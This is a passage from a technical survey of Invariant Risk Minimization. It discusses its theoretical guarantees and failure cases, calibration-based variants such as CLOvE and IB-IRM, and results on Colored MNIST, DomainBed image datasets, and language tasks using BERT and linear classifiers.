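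The extra solutions exist only if $a^2>1/2$, so shape must give the wrong label less than 14.6% of the time or more than 85.4%. They do not exist at the 25% error rate in Colored MNIST. They also do not change any decisions in the example above. The colour weight could exceed the shape weight only if $a$ were greater than 1, which is impossible, so the predictor always follows shape and is still right 90% of the time in the test environment. However, its outputs have the wrong magnitude, which a regulariser might have been expected to control.

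Logistic loss gives a similar result. When shape is wrong 5% of the time in both training environments and colour is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other, full IRM gives every example a logit of size 2.94. The best predictor whose IRMv1 penalty is zero gives logits of size 4.98 when the cues agree and 0.90 when they disagree. Direct calculation gives 4.68 and 1.21 for ERM, so an infinite penalty weight makes the most extreme logits larger than ERM's.

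Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the 10%, 20% and 25% error rates, using squared loss and 100 randomly chosen settings. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 was clearly better on the original dataset. For both methods, the network with the lowest training objective had a test loss of about 0.5, no better than always outputting zero. IRMv1 was not worse than ERM, as the theory predicts for exact solutions. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, especially when colour was the stable feature. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

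### Sampling noise

Sampling noise can also remove solutions that should exist, as it did for the shape cue in the one-number model. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. With these exact frequencies, the zero-penalty condition selects the shape-only predictor. They then imitated a finite sample by changing each frequency by at most half a percentage point, which is a typical error for shape with about 7,500 examples per environment.

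After this change, only the zero predictor had zero penalty. For small $\lambda$, IRMv1 gave nearly the same predictor as before, but as $\lambda$ increased, the predictor's output jumped to zero. We can roughly calculate that the jump happens at a $\lambda$ of about 10,000, which is well within the range that people use on Colored MNIST.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ could go to infinity if the number of examples also grows fast enough, but they do not work out the rate. For full IRM, they propose accepting a classifier whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best in each environment. They leave open how to do this in practice.

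### Requiring calibration in every environment

Wald and colleagues address the two-bit problem by requiring calibration in every training environment. This rules out the non-invariant predictor, because its outputs of 0.956 and 0.294 do not match the average labels. That leaves only the constant predictor and the shape-only predictor, which has the lower ordinary loss.

To train for calibration, they add a penalty called CLOvE. In an environment with $m$ examples, it is

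$$\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the network's confidence in its chosen label, $c_i$ is 1 if that label is right and 0 otherwise, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two confidences are. With a suitable kernel, overconfidence at one level cannot cancel underconfidence at another, as it does in IRMv1. Some cancellation is still possible, though. Because the formula uses only confidence, a network that is too sure of label 1 can offset this by being too unsure of label 0 at the same confidence.

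Calibration also seems to be a better guide than the IRMv1 penalty for choosing between trained networks. Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE on Colored MNIST. Across all 300, test accuracy had a correlation of $-0.92$ with calibration error and $-0.59$ with the IRMv1 penalty, both measured on held-out data from the training environments.

The link between calibration and invariance across the training environments holds for any classifier. But the proof that calibration removes spurious features assumes a linear model, Gaussian features and unlimited data. For classification with $d_{sp}$ spurious features, it also requires more than $2d_{sp}$ sufficiently varied environments. Wald and colleagues describe these results as a motivation for their method rather than a full justification.

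Requiring calibration would not rule out Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor, which agrees with the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and so is also nearly calibrated there.

### Why a non-linear classifier breaks the penalty

The two-bit problem arises because IRMv1 tests only linear classifiers. Arjovsky explains why it can't be solved by putting a small non-linear network on top of the representation and penalising the gradient with respect to all its weights. The gradient test relies on the loss being convex in the classifier's weights, and for a non-linear classifier it generally isn't. A zero gradient may then mark only a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

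A classifier with one hidden unit is enough to show the problem. Let $h$ be the network's output, and let the classifier compute

$$w(h)=s\,h+v\tanh(u\,h),$$

with $s=1$ and $u=v=0$. The derivative with respect to $v$ is zero because $\tanh(0)=0$, and the derivative with respect to $u$ is zero because $v=0$. Only the derivative with respect to $s$ is left, which is the one that IRMv1 already penalises. The non-invariant predictor in the squared-loss example therefore still has zero penalty, although suitable small values of $u$ and $v$ would lower the loss in both training environments.

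Even if the hidden unit started at other values, a zero gradient would not prove that the classifier is optimal. Arjovsky calls enforcing invariance for non-linear classifiers "a completely open research problem". CLOvE avoids the difficulty by testing the network's outputs instead of differentiating with respect to a classifier.

### How many environments are needed

Full IRM can recover the cause of a label and ignore its effect with only two training environments, even if the representation is unrestricted. Arjovsky proves this for a binary label with a discrete hidden cause and a binary hidden effect, such as shape and colour in Colored MNIST. The input can be any invertible function of the two. The effect disagrees with the label at a different rate in each environment, and the result holds for almost every pair of rates.

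The theorem's further claim that every invariant representation discards the effect is slightly too strong. One of the invariant representations that Kamath and colleagues list for the two-bit problem records only whether shape and colour agree. It depends on colour, but the best prediction from it is a constant, so it does no harm.

Kamath and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with finitely many possible inputs and labels. Suppose the probability of each input and label is an analytic function of some parameters that describe the environment, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Then for almost every choice of two or more training environments, a predictor that full IRM accepts on those environments is also invariant in all the others. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities could follow one rule across the training environments and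 another beyond them.

For the IRMv1 condition, their proof needs infinitely many training environments, enough to fill a region of the parameter space, and it guarantees only that predictors with zero penalty in the training environments also have zero penalty in others. This doesn't rule out the non-invariant predictor in the two-bit problem, which has zero penalty in both.

Arjovsky also sketches a guarantee for general non-linear models by counting equations. If the model has $k$ parameters and the representation has $r$ outputs, more than $k/r$ environments should leave only the correct solution. For the Colored MNIST network, which has about 306,000 parameters and one output, the guarantee would require more than about 306,000 environments. Arjovsky describes the theorem as mostly illustrative because it also assumes that the environments are sufficiently varied, without proving that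 this is typical for non-linear models.

### A guarantee for finite samples

Ahuja and colleagues come closest to a guarantee for IRMv1 itself. Their method chooses the predictor with the lowest loss among those whose average penalty is at most $\epsilon$. Unlike an exact condition, this threshold allows for sampling noise.

One of their results places no restriction on the form of the predictor, as long as the set of candidates $\mathcal H$ is finite. It requires more than

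$$\max\!\Big(\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\Big)\,\ln\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

training examples. Here $L$ and $L'$ bound the loss on each example and its derivative with respect to the output scale, and $\kappa$ is the smallest gap between any candidate's true penalty and $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the solution found from the sample then also meets the constraint with unlimited data, and its loss is within $\nu$ of the best possible.

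This covers a neural network if its parameters have finite precision, but the number of examples required can be impractical. The Colored MNIST network has 306,000 parameters of 32 bits each, which gives a $\ln|\mathcal H|$ of about 6.8 million. With $L'=1$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the formula requires about a trillion examples. The result also guarantees a small penalty only in the training environments, and the two-bit problem shows that a small penalty does not always mean invariance.

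Ahuja and colleagues add assumptions about the data to reach conclusions about unseen environments. Their guarantee for linear models requires at least as many environments as inputs. It also excludes, by assumption, predictors close to zero, where Chen and colleagues' network got stuck early in training. Ahuja and colleagues corrected an error in an earlier version of the proof without changing their main conclusions.

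In the polynomial version, the label is a polynomial in the hidden causes, but the input is still a linear mixture of the hidden features. For a degree-two polynomial and the 392 pixel values in a Colored MNIST image, the guarantee requires on the order of 150,000 environments.

A fully non-linear relation between input and label is allowed only when the relation and the range of inputs are the same in every environment. IRM has no clear advantage over ERM in that case, and the two methods performed about equally well on a variant of Colored MNIST in which only the mix of images changes. In another variant, where colour and label were related through a shared source of noise, IRM's test error was 45% and ERM's was 70%, but guessing would give 50%.

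All these results describe exact solutions of the constrained problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues had difficulty reaching such solutions even in a linear simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. Training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

### When full IRM minimises the worst-case loss

Finding invariant predictors does not guarantee choosing the best one. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which alone has a stable relation to the label. With half squared error, the predictor based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the predictor based on the second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ across environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, full IRM chooses the second predictor,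 whose loss in other environments can approach 0.50, the loss of a predictor that always outputs zero.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that full IRM minimises the worst-case loss under certain conditions. They divide the input into two blocks, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The possible environments are all distributions in which $Y$ has the same relation to $X_1$, so $X_2$ can be related to $Y$ in any way. The representation and the classifier can be any continuous functions, a class that large neural networks can approximate well.

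For squared loss, the theorem has four conditions:

- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- Between them, the training environments cover every possible value of $X_1$.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
- The probability density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy, the last condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible at every value of $X_1$. This excludes tasks in which the invariant features determine the label. Colored MNIST meets this condition with label noise but not without it.

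The main step of the proof shows that a representation invariant across all these environments can depend only on $X_1$, because the set of environments is so large that any dependence on $X_2$ would be unstable in some of them. The two-feature example of Kamath and colleagues does not contradict the theorem because its environments are restricted enough for a second feature to be stable as well.

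Since the theorem allows every continuous representation, it would also apply if a continuous function with a continuous inverse had mixed the two blocks of the input together. Dividing the input into blocks is therefore less restrictive than it may seem for images, where no fixed set of pixels is invariant.

The first condition is much harder to satisfy. It assumes that the training environments are enough to identify which representations are invariant everywhere, which is most of what we would want a guarantee to prove. Toyota and Fukumizu say that sufficient conditions for it are not yet known in their setting. They also leave IRMv1 out of their analysis and assume that training solves the two-level problem exactly. Their theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the one by Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose predictor slightly violates the exact constraint.

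The table lists these results by model type. All the positive results assume that training has found a solution that meets the stated condition.

| Result | Model class | Objective covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Flexible non-linear representation, Gaussian features | Gradient penalty, including IRMv1 | A nearly zero penalty is compatible with using spurious features far from the training data |
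| Kamath and colleagues, two-bit problem | Any function of two binary inputs | IRMv1 with a very large λ | Can have a higher test loss than ERM |
| Kamath and colleagues, analytic environments | Any function of finitely many inputs | Full IRM | Two environments almost always identify the invariant predictors |
| Arjovsky | Any representation of a discrete cause and a binary effect | Full IRM | Two environments are almost always enough to recover the cause |
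| Wald and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian features | Calibration in every environment | Removes spurious features if there are enough environments |
| Ahuja and colleagues, general | Any finite set of predictors | IRMv1 gradient within a tolerance | The penalty stays small on new data from the training environments |
| Ahuja and colleagues, specific | Linear and polynomial | IRMv1 gradient within a tolerance | Comes close to the invariant predictor with enough data and environments |
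| Toyota and Fukumizu | All continuous functions | Full IRM | Minimises the worst-case loss if training reveals all the invariances |

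## Deep networks on image and language benchmarks: accuracy and confidence

Larger networks that classify photographs or sentences show only some of the effects found in small models. On Colored MNIST, a heavier IRMv1 penalty makes a network less overconfident in the environment with reversed colours. On ordinary photographs, IRMv1 networks are about as overconfident as ERM networks, or more so, and are no more accurate than well-tuned ERM networks on unfamiliar images. IRMv1 succeeds most clearly on text with a strong misleading cue, when researchers train only a linear classifier on fixed features.

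### How to measure overconfidence

A network's confidence on an example is the probability it gives to its chosen label. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. To compute it, sort $N$ examples into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$, let $\text{conf}(B_m)$ be the average confidence and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of examples that the network gets right. Then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

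Suppose a network classifies 100 images. On 60 of them its confidence is 95%, but it gets only 48 right, or 80%. On the other 40 its confidence is 65%, and it gets 26 right, or 65%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6\times15=9$ percentage points.

ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's error, so errors in different bins cannot cancel, unlike in the IRMv1 penalty. But this also means that ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma assume that networks are overconfident in every bin, since recent networks tend to be. Under that assumption, a network's average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE.

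A low ECE counts in the IRMv1 penalty's favour only if the accuracy is also good, because a heavy penalty can produce a network that outputs zero for every image. On a balanced two-label dataset, that network's confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its ECE is zero.

### Better calibration on Colored MNIST

Yoshida and Naganuma trained IRMv1 networks on Colored MNIST with different values of λ. The ECE in the environment with reversed colours fell as λ rose. IRMv1 networks were about equally well calibrated in the training and test environments, while ERM networks were clearly worse calibrated in the test environment.

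Reduced reliance on colour is enough to explain most of this improvement. By direct calculation, a network that uses only colour, with ERM's logit of 1.73, has a confidence of 85%. It is right 10% of the time in the test environment, so its ECE there is 75 points. A network that uses only shape, with a logit of 1.10, has a confidence of 75% and is right 75% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Accuracy accounts for 65 points of the difference in ECE, and confidence for the other 10. The fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that the penalty limits the size of the outputs.

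Yoshida and Naganuma chose their Colored MNIST settings by accuracy in the test environment. They considered this necessary because, on this dataset, accuracy in the training environments falls as test accuracy rises.

### Rotated digits and photographs

In the other three datasets, the kind of image changes between environments, but no cue reverses. In Rotated MNIST, the training digits are rotated by 15 to 75 degrees and the test digits are upright. PACS has seven object classes, with photographs, cartoons and sketches for training and paintings for testing. VLCS has five classes and combines four collections of photographs, one of which is the test environment.

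Yoshida and Naganuma reasoned that an invariant network should be equally miscalibrated in all environments, so they compared the variance of the ECE across them. The table shows this variance with its spread over three random seeds, followed by the ECE and accuracy in the test environment. IB-IRM is a variant of IRMv1 that also penalises the variance of the network's outputs.

| | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS |
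|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of ECE, ERM | 2.21 ± 0.97 | 19.86 ± 17.38 | 17.97 ± 2.51 |
| Variance of ECE, IRMv1 | 3.61 ± 1.73 | 23.62 ± 1.77 | 65.99 ± 5.82 |
| Variance of ECE, IB-IRM | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 22.10 ± 6.39 | 5.80 ± 3.41 |
| Test ECE, ERM | 5.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Test ECE, IRMv1 | 5.7 | 13.0 | 22.8 |
| Test ECE, IB-IRM | 2.4 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Test accuracy, ERM | 88.3% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Test accuracy, IRMv1 | 89.7% | 76.9% | 67.7% |
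| Test accuracy, IB-IRM | 85.4% | 75.5% | 69.5% |

The variance is higher for IRMv1 than for ERM on all three datasets, but the difference is clear only on VLCS, where the variances correspond to standard deviations across environments of about 8 points for IRMv1 and 4 for ERM. On PACS, the spread across ERM's seeds is more than four times the difference between the methods.

A high variance is not the same as overconfidence, since a network that is 20 points overconfident in every environment has a variance of zero. Nor is it a reliable sign that the network lacks invariance. Suppose the network in the 100-image example is right 80% of the time at 95% confidence, and 65% of the time at 65% confidence, in every environment. A given confidence then corresponds to the same accuracy everywhere, but the ECE is 9 points where 60% of the images fall in the upper bin and 3 points where only 20%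 do.

The test ECE is better evidence about overconfidence. IRMv1 and ERM have about the same ECE on Rotated MNIST and PACS, but on VLCS it is 22.8 for IRMv1 and 12.6 for ERM. If both networks are overconfident in every bin, the average confidence is about 90% for IRMv1 and 83% for ERM, even though IRMv1 is slightly less accurate. IRMv1 also has a higher cross-entropy on the VLCS test images (1.63 compared with 0.97), whereas an output regulariser should have the opposite effect.

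A likely reason is that photographs have few wrong labels, so a network can fit nearly all of them, and the penalty then no longer restrains its outputs. Another possible explanation is that IRMv1 trained for more steps, which could have raised its confidence. Yoshida and Naganuma ended each run when it reached a set accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, so the number of steps could differ between methods. They chose that threshold to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible. Early stopping may also hide overconfidence that would develop later in either method.

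### Penalising the outputs directly

IB-IRM is based on the information bottleneck, the idea that a representation should keep as little information about the input as it can while still predicting the label. Its penalty in each environment is

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2+\gamma\,\text{Var}(\Phi),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the output variance.

The one-number model shows why the variance term matters. Suppose a predictor is always right and gives logits of $m$ and $-m$ to equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks as $m$ grows past 1.28, but the variance is $m^2$ and keeps growing. Without the variance term, no finite $m$ minimises the loss. By direct calculation, with the variance term at $\gamma=0.01$ and no IRMv1 term, the best logit is about 2.8, a probability of 94%.

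Averaged over the three datasets, the test ECE was 7.5 for IB-IRM, 10.2 for ERM and 13.8 for IRMv1, and their accuracies differed by at most 1.3 points. On Colored MNIST, raising $\gamma$ improved both accuracy and calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that compressing information helps a network learn invariant features. On the photographs, a simpler explanation for the better calibration is that the variance term keeps the logits small. Their comparison does not include ERM with only the variance term added, which would help separate these explanations.

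Yoshida and Naganuma also write that IB-IRM had the smallest average variance of ECE, at 9.4, but their figures give 9.2 for IRM Game, a method that trains one classifier per environment and averages them. Bayesian IRM, whose penalty does not vanish when a network fits its data, had a test ECE of 9.9 on VLCS, much better than IRMv1's, but 18.6 on PACS, worse than IRMv1's.

### Accuracy on DomainBed

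*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed suite and used it to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. For the five datasets not based on MNIST, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images.

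With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, average test accuracy was 66.0% for IRM and 67.0% for ERM. Most of the difference comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM was about 0.2 points behind on average. Choosing settings by leaving out one training environment at a time gave 62.9% for IRM and 63.8% for ERM.

IRM had higher average accuracy than ERM, 69.2% to 68.9%, only when settings were chosen on data from the test environment. This lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM was about 1.8 points behind on average.

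The theory gives little reason to expect IRM to do better on these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, apart from Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between an image and its label. Ahuja and colleagues found that neither IRM nor empirical risk minimisation has a clear advantage in that case.

Later results are similar. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives updated results from the official DomainBed repository for six datasets, on which IRM averages 70.6% and ERM 70.9%. The table compares the two sets of results on the four photograph and picture datasets that both include. Each cell gives the IRM figure first, then the ERM figure.

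| Dataset | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | DomainBed repository |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.4 / 85.7 | 83.5 / 85.5 |
| VLCS | 78.1 / 77.4 | 78.5 / 77.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.6 / 67.5 | 64.3 / 66.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.9 / 47.2 | 47.6 / 46.1 |

Both times, IRM is slightly ahead on VLCS and Terra Incognita and behind on PACS and Office-Home. No gap in the table is larger than 2.2 points.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that requiring invariance across more environments can only reduce the information that features carry about the label. Their theorem doesn't directly explain IRM's results, because it concerns features whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires the distribution of the label given the features to be the same.

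A better pre-trained network can matter more than the choice between IRM and ERM. Nguyen and colleagues list ERM's average accuracy on PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet as 59.8% with ResNet-50 and 61.9% with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Yoshida and Slavakis, who developed the extrapolated penalties, also start from the observation that IRM methods often fail to beat well-tuned ERM.

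### Natural language inference

The image benchmarks do not show whether IRMv1 can remove a known spurious cue from a large pre-trained network. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They used three increasingly realistic settings and chose λ and the stopping point without using the test environments.

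In the first setting, the premise is a single letter, a or b, and the hypothesis is a or b followed by c or d. The hypothesis follows from the premise if their first letters match, but 25% of the training labels are wrong. The hypothesis's second letter agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never agrees with it in the test environment. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% in the test environment, while IRMv1 scored 75.4% and 100%. Because there are only eight possible inputs, the network cannot memorise individual wrong labels, so some training errors always remain for the penalty to act on.

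In the second setting, they fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on about 549,000 real sentence pairs. They added an artificial token before each hypothesis. The token matched the pair's label, one of three, 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

| How often the token matches the label | 80% | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRMv1 | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
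| BERT trained without tokens | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

IRMv1 again did better than ERM when the token was misleading, but it recovered only about 44% of the accuracy that ERM lost to the token. Dranker and colleagues point out that the meaning of the sentences predicts the label about 90% of the time, and the token only 80%, so even ERM gains less by relying on the token. The penalty also has fewer errors to act on than in the first setting. Choe and colleagues saw a similar loss of advantage when they removed the label noise from Colored MNIST.

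The third setting used biases already present in the data. For example, a hypothesis with a negation such as "not" is more likely to contradict its premise, so a model can often guess the label without reading the premise. To build two environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone and sorted the examples by whether this model was confidently right, confidently wrong or unsure. They mixed the examples so that the bias gave the right label in 70% of the biased examples in one environment and 90% in the other.

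On examples where the bias was misleading, accuracy was 65.1% for IRMv1 and 62.6% for ERM. For a second bias, which comes from words shared between the two sentences, IRMv1 scored 64.1 and ERM 62.7 on a measure that weights both classes equally. Both gains are small given the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points for IRMv1 on the first bias and 3.9 on the second. Part of the difficulty comes from the examples themselves, since two of five human annotators disagreed with the majority on 31% of the misleading examples for the first bias, compared with 11% of those where the bias was helpful.

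The gains also did not extend to two separate test sets for shortcuts of this kind, where IRMv1 performed about as well as ERM on one and worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 may reduce the biases that its environments expose, but not other biases.

They then varied the training data. IRMv1 did best relative to ERM when many examples contained the bias, when the bias was strong and, for the natural biases, when the training set was large. With little data, ERM was better on both natural biases. This fits the earlier results on Colored MNIST, where fewer images made memorisation easier and the penalty noisier.

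Some IRMv1 runs on the smaller datasets collapsed and scored close to chance even on their training data. They seem to have fallen into the trap near zero output, even though they began with pre-trained weights and a warm-up epoch at λ = 1. So a warm-up does not always prevent this in a large network when λ jumps to 10,000.

### Linear classifiers on language-model features

Grunenwald and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains on text. Besides the inserted words described earlier, they used short biographies in which gender helps predict a person's profession. For each pair of professions, one mostly male and one mostly female, gender matched the typical pattern 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The test environment completely reversed the pattern. Over ten pairs, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1.

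The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where gender is a more useful cue. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar. But IRMv1 reached only 47.1% when distinguishing attorneys from paralegals, still below chance, and its accuracy on one other pair had a standard deviation of 14 points over three seeds.

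These gains are far larger than those Dranker and colleagues found, and the two set-ups differ in ways that should matter. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 25% of the profession labels, which keeps the penalty active, and trained a linear classifier with only 768 weights, which can memorise far fewer labels than BERT. In a separate test, as they increased the label noise, ERM relied more on the misleading cue, while IRMv1's accuracy hardly changed.

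Their experiment with actors' names shows the drawback of a heavier penalty. They inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. The table gives accuracy on unaltered reviews, reviews with the expected name and reviews with the misleading one.

| | Unaltered | Expected name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
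| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the influence of the names, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews without them, so it must have weakened some useful features. At λ = 10, accuracy over all three kinds of review was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's 73.9%, but the classifier was much more sensitive to the names than at λ = 100.

None of this shows how IRMv1 affects a modern language model when all its weights are trainable. Grunenwald and colleagues leave that question to future work. Lopez-Paz suggests that IRM had limited success partly because one label per example carries only a few bits of information, too little to determine an invariant rule. He now proposes testing for invariance when a language model answers a question, not only during training.

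### Output size and overfitting

Accuracy and ECE are indirect measures of regularisation. Suppose two networks are both 99% accurate, one with a constant confidence of 99% and the other with 99.999%. Their ECEs differ by only about one point, but their logits are 4.6 and 11.5. Few of these studies report logit sizes, so a large effect of the penalty on the outputs could go undetected.

Few of them report the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on fresh examples from the same environments. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a drop in accuracy under reversed cues comes from overfitting or from reliance on the cue.

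The closest evidence on whether IRMv1 reduces overfitting comes from test examples without the misleading cue. On the unbiased sentence pairs of Dranker and colleagues, accuracy was 82.6% with IRMv1 and 84.5% with ERM, and IRMv1 also did worse on the unaltered film reviews. A penalty that mainly reduced overfitting should have improved accuracy in both cases. IRMv1 may still have reduced overfitting slightly while harming useful features more.

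A direct test would train networks at several values of λ while keeping the number of steps, the weight decay and the scaling of the ordinary loss fixed. It would then record, for each training environment, logit sizes and the accuracy on both training and fresh examples. Fixing the scaling matters because the usual IRMv1 code divides the ordinary loss by λ, which can by itself prevent memorisation.
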